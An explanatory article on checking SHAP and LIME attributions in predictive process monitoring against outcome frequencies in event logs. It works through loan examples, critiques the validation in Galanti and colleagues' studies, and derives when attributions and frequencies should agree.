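# Checking explanations of predictions against case frequencies in event logs

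## Event logs, predictions and what an attribution says

Predictive process monitoring forecasts how a running business process will end, such as whether a bank will send a loan application to manual review, how many more days an insurance claim will take, or what a repair will cost. Machine-learning models make these forecasts after learning from records of earlier executions of the same process. Most of these models are too complex for people to follow, so researchers pair them with attribution methods, which identify the attributes that raised or lowered a prediction. If an analyst reads that "home loan" raised the predicted chance of a manual review, an obvious test is to count how often home loans went to manual review in the records. The count is quick to make but takes longer to interpret correctly, because it describes past cases, while the attribution describes the model.

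*Interpretable and explainable machine learning methods for predictive process monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2025) reviews 107 studies. Of these, 65 predict the outcome of a process, 30 predict the next event and 23 predict a time-related quantity. About a quarter of the studies use the same log of loan applications at a Dutch financial institute.

### A log of five loan applications

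An event log records past executions of a process. Real logs hold thousands of executions, but this invented one holds five, with the handler and day of each event in brackets.

| Case | Purpose | Customer | Events in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | new | Submit (web, day 0), Check credit (Ana, 1), Manual review (Ben, 4), Decide (Ben, 9) |
| 2 | home | new | Submit (web, day 0), Check credit (Ana, 1), Request documents (Ana, 2), Request documents (Ana, 6), Manual review (Cleo, 11), Decide (Cleo, 15) |
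| 3 | home | existing | Submit (web, day 0), Check credit (Ana, 1), Decide (Ben, 3) |
| 4 | car | new | Submit (web, day 0), Check credit (Ana, 1), Request documents (Ana, 2), Decide (Ben, 7) |
| 5 | car | existing | Submit (web, day 0), Check credit (Ana, 1), Decide (Ana, 2) |

Each row is a case, meaning one execution of the process. An event is one recorded step, and the list of events in a case is its trace. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) defines every event as having an activity name, a timestamp and a case number, and possibly further attributes. Purpose and customer are case attributes, which keep one value throughout the case. The handler is an event attribute and can change from step to step.

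While a case is running, the model receives only its first events, called a prefix, and predicts an outcome from them. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues, 2022) defines the outcome as a function of the full trace and the number of events so far. After two events, case 1 has eight days to go and a manual review ahead of it. After three events, the review has already happened, so the answer to "will a manual review still occur?" has changed from yes to no. Because the outcome can change during a case, anyone who counts outcomes in a log has to fix the point from which to count.

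### From prefix to model input

Most prediction models need a row of numbers that has the same length for every case. Prefixes differ in length and contain words as well as numbers, so an encoding has to convert each prefix into such a row.

The first four events of case 2 run up to the second request for documents on day 6. A simple encoding of these events keeps only the case attributes and the features of the last event: purpose = home, customer = new, activity = Request documents, handler = Ana. It drops the earlier events, including the fact that Ana had to ask twice. Activity counts restore some of this information: Submit 1, Check credit 1, Request documents 2, Manual review 0, Decide 0. But they lose the order of the steps. Teinemaa and colleagues also describe an index encoding, which gives each event its own set of columns. It loses nothing, but the row grows with every event, so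 it only works for prefixes of equal length.

One-hot encoding turns the words into numbers. The activity attribute has five possible values in this log, so it becomes five columns, with a 1 for the value that occurred and a 0 for the others. Request documents becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). An explanation can give a column credit for a prediction even when the column holds a 0. Galanti, Coma-Puig and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, translate this into the statement that the attribute is *not* that column's value.

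Each prefix of each past case then becomes one training row, paired with the outcome from that point on. For the prefix above, the outcome is "yes, a manual review is still to come", or nine days if the model predicts remaining time. Longer cases supply more rows. If complete traces are left out, case 2 supplies five rows and case 5 supplies two. Teinemaa and colleagues point out that this imbalance biases the model towards long cases. A common remedy is to cap the prefix length, at around 20 events in some of the work they review.

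Two types of model are common. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees one after another, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes events in sequence, one encoded vector per event, so it needs no counts. Galanti and colleagues compared an LSTM with CatBoost, a gradient boosting library, on six real logs. CatBoost had the smaller average error whenever the outcome was a time or a cost, but results were mixed when the outcome was whether an activity occurred. In the Dutch loan log, CatBoost's predictions of remaining time were off by 6.5 days on average, while a case lasts 7.9 days on average. An attribution explains a model's prediction whether or not that prediction is correct.

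### Shapley attributions

SHAP and LIME are the two most popular attribution methods in process prediction, according to *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP, the players are the attributes, and the amount divided among them is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction, called the baseline.

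Write d for the number of attributes, S for any set of attributes that leaves out attribute i, and v(S) for the model's average prediction when only the attributes in S are known. The attribution to i is

φ(i) = Σ over all S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the change in the prediction when attribute i becomes known in addition to those in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weight as the probability that exactly the members of S would come before i if the attributes became known one at a time in random order. The attribution is therefore the average change that i brings, over all orders of arrival.

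With two attributes the sum fits on a few lines. Suppose that a model predicts the chance of a manual review immediately after submission. At that point all five cases have the same activity, handler and counts, so only purpose and customer can make a difference. The model gives 90% for a home loan to a new customer, 40% for a home loan to an existing customer, 30% for a car loan to a new customer and 10% for a car loan to an existing customer. For case 1, a home loan to a new customer, the four values of v are these:

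| Known attributes | Calculation | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | average of the five cases' predictions | 52% |
| purpose = home | home loan, with the customer type of each of the five cases in turn | 70% |
| customer = new | new customer, with the purpose of each of the five cases in turn | 66% |
| both | the prediction for case 1 | 90% |

Both weights are 1/2. Adding the purpose first raises the prediction by 18 points, from 52% to 70%, and adding it second raises it by 24 points, from 66% to 90%. The attribution to purpose = home is the average, +21 percentage points. The same calculation for customer = new averages 14 and 20 and gives +17. The two attributions sum to 38 points, the difference between the baseline of 52% and the prediction of 90%. Shapley values always sum to this difference, a property called efficiency.

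These attributions are interventional because the calculation filled in the unknown attribute without regard to the known one. Conditional attributions, which fill in the unknown attribute from the cases that match on the known one, would be 20.7 and 17.3. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists several such variants. Their results can differ much more in larger problems than they do here.

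Changing the baseline also changes the attributions. If the analyst asks why case 1 has a higher prediction than case 5, the car loan to an existing customer, the baseline is 10% instead of 52%. Purpose = home now receives +45 points and customer = new receives +35. The attribution to "home" has more than doubled even though the model and the prediction are the same, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

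The usual baseline is easy to confuse with the average outcome in the log. Galanti and colleagues define it as the average prediction, but then explain an attribution as a deviation from the average value observed in the log. In the small log, the average prediction is 52%, while two of the five cases, or 40%, went to manual review. The two averages would be close if the model were well calibrated, but nothing in the Shapley formula makes them close.

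A positive attribution means that the attribute raised the prediction, which is bad when the prediction is a cost, and a negative one means that the attribute lowered it. In case 3, the home loan to an existing customer, purpose = home adds 15 points and customer = existing subtracts 27, which takes the prediction from the baseline of 52% to 40%. An attribution has the same unit as the prediction: days for remaining time, euros for cost and percentage points for a probability. Some analyses use log odds instead of probabilities, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) does for loan defaults, and an attribution of 0.2 then does not mean 20 points.

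The attributions for "home" are +21 points in cases 1 and 2 and +15 in case 3. Galanti and colleagues describe the model as a whole by averaging the attributions of each attribute value over many predictions. The average for the three home loans is +19 points, which a dashboard would present as the influence claim that purpose = home raises the chance of a manual review.

Real models have far more than two attributes, and each additional attribute doubles the number of sets S. With twenty attributes there are more than a million combinations. For tree-based models such as CatBoost, a shortcut called TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in reasonable time. For other models, the software usually samples combinations, which adds some error to the attribution before it is compared with a log.

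### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to copies of the case with some attributes changed. LIME obtains the complex model's prediction for each copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how, for tables of data, LIME first divides numeric attributes into ranges, four by default, so that the explanation refers to an amount between two bounds. Case 1 has four possible copies: unchanged, with another purpose, with another customer type, or with both changed. If the four occur equally often and each change halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model gives 50 points to "home" and 40 to "new", where the Shapley values were 21 and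 17. The results differ because LIME compares a home loan with a car loan in the neighbourhood of this case, whereas the Shapley value compares it with the average over all five cases, three of which are home loans. LIME's coefficients also need not add up to the complex model's prediction, and here the linear model puts case 1 at 87% instead of 90%. SHAP also has a regression version, which weights the copies so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

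### Counting in the log

The attributions so far use only the model's predictions and the attribute values, not the recorded endings of the five cases. They would be the same if every application had gone to manual review.

Three of the five cases are home loans, and two of those three went to manual review. The conditional frequency of a manual review given purpose = home is therefore 2/3, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all relevant cases that have the outcome, here 2/5, or 40%. For a numeric outcome such as remaining time, averages replace shares.

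Support is the number of distinct cases behind a conditional frequency, which is three for "home". A common mistake is to count rows instead of cases. Without the complete traces, the training table for this log has 15 rows, and ten of them belong to home loans because cases 1 and 2 are long. Counting rows would therefore give ten observations, although there are only three applications. With a support of three, a different ending in one home loan would change the conditional frequency by 33 percentage points.

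### The model, the log and the cause

"Home loans raise the chance of a manual review" can be a statement about a model, a set of records or how the bank works, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

As a statement about the model, it means that the prediction goes up when the purpose is "home". An attribution is meant to describe this effect, and it is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model does, whether the model is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan based on an algorithm. This applicant needs to know how that particular algorithm works, including any mistakes in it, because it determines the decision.

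If the sentence is read as a statement about the log, it means that home loans went to manual review more often than loans in general. Counting the cases establishes this without a model, and the result stays the same when the bank replaces its model. Chen and colleagues contrast the loan applicant with cancer researchers who train a model on gene activity to find out which genes are associated with the response to a drug. These researchers care about the patients' biology and use a model only to learn about it.

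Managers usually want a causal reading, which would tell them whether the bank would have skipped the review if the same applicant had asked for a car loan. Neither the attribution nor the count can settle that. Perhaps the bank reviews only large loans, and home loans are usually large. A small home loan would then pass without review, even though the model uses the loan's purpose and the log shows that purpose is associated with review. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) says that standard models "merely exploit associations", and a causal reading needs further assumptions about how the data were generated.

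*The WHY in Business Processes* (2023) argues that time order alone can misrepresent which steps depend on which. Process data make it especially easy to read an attribution causally, because events are ordered in time and earlier steps look like causes of later ones. In the account closures at an Italian bank that Galanti and colleagues studied, for example, the activity "Request Created" raises the predicted remaining time because it always comes at the beginning, when most of the work is still ahead, so deleting it would not speed up the process.

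Yaacov and colleagues do offer causal explanations, but of the model's predictions. Their method looks for the events in a trace that caused a prediction, in the sense that the model could have predicted something else if other events had been in their place.

Agreement between model and data does not help identify causes either. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on messages outside its training data. A LIME explanation listed the word "Posting" among the reasons for a prediction. The word appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The explanation therefore fits the count almost perfectly, but the word has nothing to do with atheism. Together, the explanation and the count exposed a flaw in the dataset.

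### The check in its simplest form

The simplest way to check an influence claim is to compute how often past cases with the attribute value had the outcome and compare this conditional frequency with the base rate. The frequency should be above the base rate if the value is claimed to raise the chance of the outcome, and below it if the value is claimed to lower that chance.

For purpose = home, the attribution averages +19 points, and the conditional frequency of 67% is 27 points above the base rate of 40%. The two figures agree in direction but not in size. There is no reason yet to expect the sizes to match, because the first is a difference between predictions and the second is a difference between frequencies of recorded endings.

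The same pattern appears at full scale in the Italian bank's log. According to Galanti and colleagues, the closure type "Inheritance", which applies when the account holder has died, raises the predicted remaining time by a little over two days on average. In the log, those closures took 29 days, compared with 14 days for the others.

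## How published studies have compared explanations with the log

The comparison of 29 days with 14 comes from a pair of studies that contain the clearest published use of the check. In 2020, Galanti and colleagues explained the predictions of an LSTM. In 2022, a partly different team with the same first author explained those of CatBoost. Both teams report the check in remarks beside charts, often with the words "a further analysis of the data", rather than as a separate experiment, so readers have to work out from the figures what the teams counted.

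### From attributions to charts

Both teams trained their models on two-thirds of the cases in each log and tested them on the rest. They computed Shapley attributions for every prefix of every test case, so the explanations show how a model handles cases it was not trained on. This produced too many attributions to read one by one, and the teams condensed them in different ways.

In 2020, Galanti and colleagues summarised attributions in a heatmap. They first discarded the attributions close to the average. For each remaining statement, they counted the prefixes in which it raised the prediction and subtracted those in which it lowered the prediction. "Closure type is not Inheritance" scored −71,598 for remaining time, the largest value in the chart. Because the score counts prefixes rather than days, it doesn't measure how much the statement lowered the predictions, and it favours statements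 that hold for most cases.

In 2022, Galanti and colleagues replaced the heatmap with a bar chart of the average attribution for each attribute value. For numeric attributes, a small decision tree first divided the range into intervals, such as "case cost below 1.83 euros". The bars show the size of an influence in days, euros or probability. An average can be large even if it is based on few cases, as with incidents handled in the Netherlands in one log. Averaging over prefixes also gives long cases more weight.

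### Account closures at the bank

The bank's log contains 32,429 closures, which took 15.5 days on average. Galanti and colleagues concluded from the longer duration of inheritances that CatBoost had learned to use the closure type. The attribution alone shows that. The log also shows that using the closure type was justified, because inheritances did take longer.

The paper does not give the number of inheritances, but we can estimate it from the averages. If inheritances took 29 days on average, other closures 14 and all closures 15.5, about a tenth of the closures were inheritances. Allowing for rounding, the share is between 6% and 14%, or about 2,000 to 4,400 cases. Durations in this log vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 33 days, but with that many cases a 15-day gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

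A second closure type, "Porting", in which the customer moves services and the balance to another account, also raises the predicted remaining time. Galanti and colleagues report that these closures took 24 days, but they give no figure alongside it for comparison. The average of 15.5 days, given elsewhere in the paper, supports the claim. Both comparisons use the duration of the whole case, although the model predicts the time remaining after each event, and the two are the same only at the first event.

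For another outcome, the study does give counts. The bank wanted to know in advance whether a closure would need a director's authorisation, which costs time and money. Three attribute values raised the predicted chance of this, and the log showed the following:

| Attribute value | Cases | Authorisation requested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure type: Bank Recess (the bank closes the account) | 7,174 | 5,117 | 71% |
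| Closure reason: open a new account in the same department | 504 | 383 | 76% |
| Closure reason: keep the account, move it to another department | 209 | 177 | 85% |

Whether these shares support the claims depends on how often closures in general need authorisation, and the paper does not give this base rate. If the counts cover the whole log, the base rate is between 16% and 94%, because 5,117 of the 32,429 closures were Bank Recess cases that needed authorisation and 2,057 were Bank Recess cases that did not. At a base rate of 80%, two of the three claims would have the wrong direction. A rate that high is improbable, since Galanti and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the bank's contingency activities, including this one, occur infrequently. The three claims are therefore probably right, but readers need both papers to see this. The attribution for Bank Recess, 0.70, happens to be close to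 the observed 71%, but the two measure different things.

For a third outcome, Galanti and colleagues calculated the share in the wrong direction. Two closure types, Porting and Bank Recess, raised the predicted chance of a back-office adjustment, a form of rework. To confirm this, they report that more than two-thirds of all adjustments occurred in closures of these two types. Testing the claim requires the share of such closures that needed an adjustment. If the two types made up two-thirds of all closures, they would account for two-thirds of the adjustments even if closure type made no difference.

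### Incidents at Volvo

The 2020 study also covers 7,554 cases from an incident management system at Volvo IT Belgium. The company wanted its first-line support teams to solve most incidents without passing them to the second or third line. An LSTM predicted whether one of these higher lines would be involved. In the explanations, the prediction was lowered when the country was Poland and raised when it was India. Galanti and colleagues report that, in the log, a higher line worked on 18% of the incidents handled in Poland and 79% of those handled in India.

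The paper again omits the base rate, but this matters less here because the two claims are in opposite directions. Both claims hold if the base rate is between 18% and 79%, and one still holds if it is outside this range. A bigger problem is that the paper omits the support, the number of incidents each percentage is based on. A share of 18% could mean 9 of 50 incidents or 900 of 5,000, and only the larger sample would be strong evidence about future incidents.

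Two years later, Galanti and colleagues explained the same outcome in the same log with CatBoost, and products rather than countries dominated the chart. They reported that the data confirmed these explanations too. Both sets of claims can be true of the log, because many attributes can be associated with the same outcome. The change of chart may also account for part of the difference. But an analyst could not determine from a count in the log whether a particular model relied on the country or on the product.

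The company also suspected that employees were setting incidents to the status "Wait - User" to hide delays. According to the LSTM's explanations, cases from India and cases involving two products were more likely to get this status. Galanti and colleagues found it in 63% of the cases from India and in 85% and 66% of those for the products, although one product number in the explanation does not match the one in the count. They took these shares as confirmation. But the model's AUROC was only 0.50, which is what guessing would achieve. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. So the agreement they reported was for a model that, overall, could not tell cases with the status from cases without it.

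### What the comparisons leave out

Six comparisons in the two studies, all in the 2022 paper, include the number of cases they are based on. A few others include a baseline from different cases alongside the observed figure, such as the 14 days for closures other than inheritances. No comparison includes both a case count and a baseline.

None of the comparisons comes with an interval, a range of underlying shares that would fit the count reasonably well. A 95% interval for the 177 of 209 closures that needed authorisation runs from about 79% to 89%, which is narrow enough for most purposes. Readers cannot calculate an interval for Poland and India because they do not know the number of cases.

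The attributions come from held-out cases, but neither paper states whether the log figures do too. At least one figure must include training cases, because it counts 65,800 cases in a log of traffic fines whose held-out third contains only about 42,000. Counting training cases makes agreement easier to reach, because a model learns the associations in those cases, including accidental ones. An accidental association would tend to disappear in held-out cases, so a frequency from those cases alone could expose it.

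Neither study reports a failed comparison, although two of the published figures suggest disagreement with the explanations. In a help-desk log, the 2020 model predicted less remaining time for tickets with seriousness 1 than for those with seriousness 2, but the tickets with seriousness 1 took six days longer. In the traffic-fine log, Galanti and colleagues treated a frequency of 7% as confirming that one event lowers the chance of debt collection, and a frequency of 3% as confirming that another raises it. The authors did not set a criterion for agreement beforehand, and since they accepted both frequencies as confirmation, it is hard to say what result they would have rejected.

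### How the authors chose the claims

Neither paper gives a rule for selecting the claims to compare with the log. The claims were not selected by the size of the attribution. In one of them, Porting lowered the predicted chance of a director's authorisation by 0.80, more than Bank Recess raised it, but the paper reports a count from the log only for Bank Recess.

Many other claims rely on the researchers' knowledge of the process. For the Dutch loan log, the 2022 study explains four outcomes without giving any observed frequencies. For example, it notes that a declined application usually ends soon afterwards, so the decline should lower the predicted remaining time. This reasoning is plausible, but it works best for explanations that an analyst would have expected anyway.

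Counting past cases would have been more informative where the process offers no obvious reason for a feature's effect on the prediction. In the bank's log, work on a Saturday raised the predicted chance of a back-office adjustment by 0.20. Galanti and colleagues call this interesting but do not say how often adjustments followed Saturday work. In the incident log, the involvement of three named employees raised the predicted remaining time by ten days, and they give no figure from past cases for this either. A manager might well act on such a claim, and the employees would want to know whether past cases support it.

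The study reports the effect of one activity with opposite signs. In the description of the dashboard, "Network Adjustment Requested" lowers the predicted cost of a closure by 2.99 euros on average. In the appendix, the same activity raises the cost by about 2 euros, which the authors explain by rework. The attributions could differ because the dashboard shows running cases and the appendix shows completed ones, or one description could be a mistake. Comparing the average cost of past closures with and without the activity would have shown which sign fits the log.

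The more formal evaluation in the 2022 study tested how well people could read the dashboard. Twenty participants carried out 18 tasks with it, such as finding out how much Bank Recess changes the predicted cost, and scored 86% on average. No task required them to judge whether the explanation was correct.

### Later and related work

*Explainable Predictive and Prescriptive Process Analytics of Customizable Business KPIs*, Galanti's 2023 doctoral thesis, repeats the comparisons from the 2022 study, including the traffic-fine figure of 3%. It adds one from the purchasing process of a technology company, where a model predicted the time from an order to the submission of its last invoice. If more than 17% of the invoices came from a certain vendor, the prediction rose by 70 days on average. In the log, the process took 157 days when this vendor was involved, against an average of 36 days.

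This comparison includes a reference figure but still doesn't give the support (the number of cases). The claim also concerns cases in which the vendor supplied more than 17% of the invoices, while the observed average covers all cases involving the vendor. The gap of 121 days makes the direction plausible, but without the number of cases, a few extremely slow orders could explain it.

Prescriptive analytics extends prediction by recommending what to do next in a running case. *Explainable Process Prescriptive Analytics* (Padella, de Leoni and colleagues, 2022) explains such recommendations by comparing the attributions before and after the recommended activity. In one of the Volvo incidents, product 542 added almost 400 hours to the predicted total time, but about 280 hours with the recommended activity. The paper does not report how long past incidents with this product took.

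Padella and colleagues used past cases to evaluate the recommendations themselves. For each running case, they looked for test cases in which the same sequence of activities was followed by the recommended one, and averaged the outcomes of those cases. In the bank's log, an undesired activity occurred in 34% of these cases, compared with 96% for the activities employees had actually chosen. This evaluation has held-out cases and a comparison group. The same procedure could have supplied frequencies for the explanations, but they left objective validation of the explanations to future work. The 2022 CatBoost study and the thesis do the same.

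In *Explainable Predictive Decision Mining for Operational Support*, Park, Küsters and colleagues used SHAP to explain predictions of which path a case will take at a decision point. They examined the explanations on a simulated purchasing process for which they had written the decision rules, so they could compare the explanations with the rules instead of with a count of cases. Under one rule, customs holds an order if it comes from outside the EU and the base price per item is above 50 euros.

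A known rule is a stricter standard for checking an explanation than a frequency. Suppose customs holds every order from outside the EU that is above a price limit, and half of the non-EU orders are above it. A count would show that customs holds 50% of non-EU orders. If the share of expensive orders changed, this frequency would change too, even though the rule stayed the same. An analyst with a real log usually has only the frequency.

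## When an attribution and a frequency should agree

Anyone who tests an attribution against a frequency assumes that the two should point in the same direction. Galanti and colleagues did not derive this assumption, and it holds only under certain conditions. For an accurate model, the difference between the frequency and the base rate is one term in a conditional Shapley attribution. The other terms can have the opposite sign, so a correct attribution can fail the check. Counting cases also does not involve the model, so the check can miss an incorrect attribution.

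### What a count has in common with a Shapley value

X denotes the attributes of a case when the model makes its prediction, and x denotes their values in the case the analyst wants explained. f(X) is the predicted probability that the outcome occurs (Y = 1). As before, v(S) is the average prediction when only the attributes in S are known. Conditional and interventional attributions take this average over different cases.

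The conditional value function averages over the cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional value function keeps the known values fixed and takes the values of the other attributes from all cases, whether or not they match:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Sundararajan and Najmi give a simple procedure for computing the conditional version from data. It starts with all rows, deletes those that differ from the case in the attribute that has just become known, and averages the predictions for the remaining rows. An analyst computing a conditional frequency for a single attribute does almost the same thing, but averages recorded outcomes instead of predictions.

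If the model is correct, the two averages are equal. Suppose that f(X) = P(Y=1 | X), so that the prediction is the true probability for every combination of attributes. Averaging over the cases with one particular value then gives

E[ f(X) | X_i = x_i ] = E[ P(Y=1 | X) | X_i = x_i ] = P(Y=1 | X_i = x_i)

The conditional frequency in the log estimates the right-hand side. When no attribute is known, the same argument gives E[f(X)] = P(Y=1), which the base rate estimates. The conditional frequency minus the base rate therefore estimates v({i}) − v(∅), the change in the prediction when attribute i is the first to become known. Martin and Haufe (2026) write this term as E[Y|X_i] − E[Y] in *cc-Shapley* and describe it as free of context because it ignores all other attributes.

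In the Shapley formula, this first term has a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of attributes, so it has half the weight with two attributes and a twentieth with twenty. The remaining weight is on the changes attribute i makes when other attributes are already known, and a simple count contains no information about those changes.

The model only has to be right on average: its average prediction for the cases with the value must equal their frequency, and its average prediction for all cases must equal the base rate. It can still be wrong about individual combinations. The derivation also works for remaining time or cost, with averages in place of shares. But if the model is systematically wrong about the cases with the value, even the first term will differ from the count.

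### A correct attribution that fails the check

Suppose that a log contains 200 loan applications. A = 1 means that a broker submitted the application, and B = 1 means that documents are missing. Of the 100 applications from brokers, 80 lack documents, and of the 100 submitted directly, 20 do. The model predicts the chance of a manual review as f = 0.2 − 0.1A + 0.6B. It is correct, because the share of reviews in each group equals the prediction:

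| Group | Cases | Manual reviews | Share and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, documents missing (A=1, B=1) | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Broker, documents complete (A=1, B=0) | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Direct, documents missing (A=0, B=1) | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Direct, documents complete (A=0, B=0) | 80 | 16 | 20% |

In the formula, A has a coefficient of −0.1, so the model always predicts a lower chance of review for a broker's application than for a direct one with the same documents. Yet 58 of the 100 broker applications went to review, which is 13 percentage points above the base rate of 45% (90 of 200). An analyst who relied on this frequency would reject the claim that a broker lowers the prediction.

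For a broker application with missing documents, the value functions are as follows:

| Known attributes | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 45% |
| A=1 | 40% | 58% |
| B=1 | 75% | 72% |
| both | 70% | 70% |

Under the interventional value function, learning that A=1 lowers the prediction by 5 points, both when A comes first (45% to 40%) and when it comes second (75% to 70%), so the attribution to A is −5 points. This is half the coefficient of −10 points because the baseline averages over all applications, half of which already come from brokers.

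Under the conditional value function, A raises the prediction by 13 points when it comes first and lowers it by 2 when it comes second, for an average of +5.5 points. The 13 points equal the frequency minus the base rate, as the derivation requires. They are positive because applications submitted by a broker are much more likely to have missing documents, so A's attribution includes part of the effect of B.

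The two attributions have opposite signs for the same case and the same correct model. Only the conditional one passes the check, although the interventional one describes what the model does with A. In the log, among applications with missing documents, 70% of those from brokers went to review, compared with 80% of those submitted directly. Among complete applications, the shares were 10% for brokers and 20% for direct submissions. Splitting the count by a second attribute is called stratifying, and here it makes the frequencies agree with the interventional attribution.

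### When the two must agree

An attribution and a frequency are guaranteed to agree when the attributes are independent of one another and the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate effect for each attribute: f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Learning the value of attribute i then changes the average prediction by g_i(x_i) − E[g_i(X_i)], whatever else is known. Every term in the Shapley formula equals this amount, so their weighted average, the attribution, does too. If the model is also correct, the frequency among cases with that value differs from the base rate by the same amount, so the two agree in both size and sign.

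The broker example would meet these conditions if half of the applications in each group lacked documents. Of the broker applications, 40% would then go to review, against a base rate of 45%. The difference of −5 points would equal both the interventional and the conditional attribution. In a simulation with three attributes, Chen and colleagues found that the two types of attribution were identical when the attributes were independent. When attributes were correlated, the conditional attributions split the credit between them.

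Even when attributes are independent, an interaction between them can make an attribution and a frequency disagree. Suppose a bank sends an application to manual review if exactly one of two automatic checks flags it. Each check flags half of the applications, independently of the other. Half of the applications flagged by the first check go to review, which is also the base rate. The frequency therefore shows no association between the first check and review, although the first check can decide the outcome. For an application flagged only by the first check, a correct model predicts a 100% chance of review, and each check receives an attribution of +25 percentage points. For an application flagged by both, the model predicts 0%, and each check receives −25.

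With a small change to this rule, the attribution and the frequency's difference from the base rate would have opposite signs. If the bank reviewed only 90% of the applications flagged by the second check alone, the frequency for the first check would be 2.5 points above the base rate, but the first check's attribution in an application flagged by both checks would still be −21 points.

Averaging solves this problem if the attributes are independent. In the original rule, the attributions of +25 and −25 cancel over all applications flagged by the first check, so their average is zero, which matches the difference in the log. This holds for any correct model because, over the cases with a given value of attribute i, v(S ∪ {i}) averages to the conditional frequency and v(S) averages to the base rate for every set S. A dashboard that averages attributions for each attribute value should therefore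 agree with the log under independence, even if many individual attributions do not.

When attributes are not independent, the average attribution can also fail to match the difference in frequency. Reviews occur in 58% of broker applications, 13 points above the base rate of 45%, but the interventional average is −5 points and the conditional average is only +4.9. The conditional average gives equal weight to the difference between 58% and the base rate and to the difference between 58% and 61.2%, the share of reviews one would expect among broker applications from their missing documents alone. A conditional attribution can therefore be negative on average even when the outcome is more frequent than the base rate, if one would expect an even higher frequency from the other attributes.

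For a correct model, the cases are these:

| Attributes | Model | Attribution in one case | Average over the cases with the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Additive | Equals frequency minus base rate | Equals frequency minus base rate |
| Independent | With interactions | Can differ, even in sign | Equals frequency minus base rate |
| Dependent | Additive or with interactions | Can differ, even in sign | Can differ, even in sign |

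König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, prove a related result about predictive power, the share of the variation in the outcome that a set of attributes explains. If two groups of attributes are independent and do not interact, their joint predictive power is the sum of their separate predictive powers. The reverse does not hold. They construct two datasets in which each of two attributes explains half of the variation and both together explain all of it. One dataset has neither interaction nor dependence, while the other has both and their effects cancel out. An analyst therefore cannot conclude that the conditions for agreement are met just because the separate predictive powers add up to the joint one.

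Event logs are unlikely to meet the conditions under which an attribution and a frequency should agree. One-hot columns for the last activity are dependent because exactly one of them contains a 1. Activity counts and elapsed time both grow as a case gets longer. Case attributes are often related too, as brokers and missing documents are. The sign of a frequency is still useful evidence about the sign of an attribution when these relations are weak, but a disagreement alone does not prove that the explanation is wrong.

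### A wrong explanation that passes

The reverse error is harder to notice. Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that uses only B and predicts 72% when documents are missing and 18% when they are complete, which are the correct shares for those two groups. A faulty explanation program then reports that the broker raised the prediction. The analyst counts the cases, finds 58% against 45% as before, and accepts the explanation, although the new model does not use A.

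Adding more cases would not reveal this error. A program that listed the attributes most strongly associated with the outcome, without using the model, would pass every such check.

In the new model, an interventional attribution gives A exactly zero, but a conditional attribution gives it +8.1 points for a broker application with missing documents. That is more than the 5.5 points in the old model, where A did have an effect. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reduce the problem to two attributes that are both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The model returns the first attribute and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above the baseline, and a conditional attribution gives each attribute 0.25.

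Conditional attributions can also give credit to attributes that have no effect on a model's predictions when the data are real. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the health records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received a nonzero conditional attribution because it is correlated with attributes that the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of the ten attributes had no effect on the predictions, but all seven received nonzero conditional attributions.

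An analyst could use the recorded predictions instead of the outcomes, which would bring the model into the comparison but would not always be enough. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) estimate Shapley values from attributes and predictions without querying the model, but they point out that different models can make identical predictions and still have different Shapley values. In the example with two identical attributes, an analyst cannot tell whether a model uses only the first or only the second without giving it an input in which they differ.

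### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed since SHAP appeared about whether it is a mistake to credit an attribute that the model ignores. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but their estimation method computes the interventional one. Lundberg and Lee presented this as an approximation that assumes independent attributes, and other researchers then tried to improve it.

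Janzing and colleagues argue that this effort was misguided because the supposed approximation was already the right quantity. They distinguish an attribute in the world from the number an analyst enters into the model. Applications submitted through a broker may tend to have missing documents, but an analyst can change the model's broker input without changing its document input. The inputs cause the model's output regardless of what causes what at the bank, and an explanation of the model should report the effect of changing an input. Averaging over the other inputs without regard to the changed one gives exactly this effect, which is why these attributions are called interventional.

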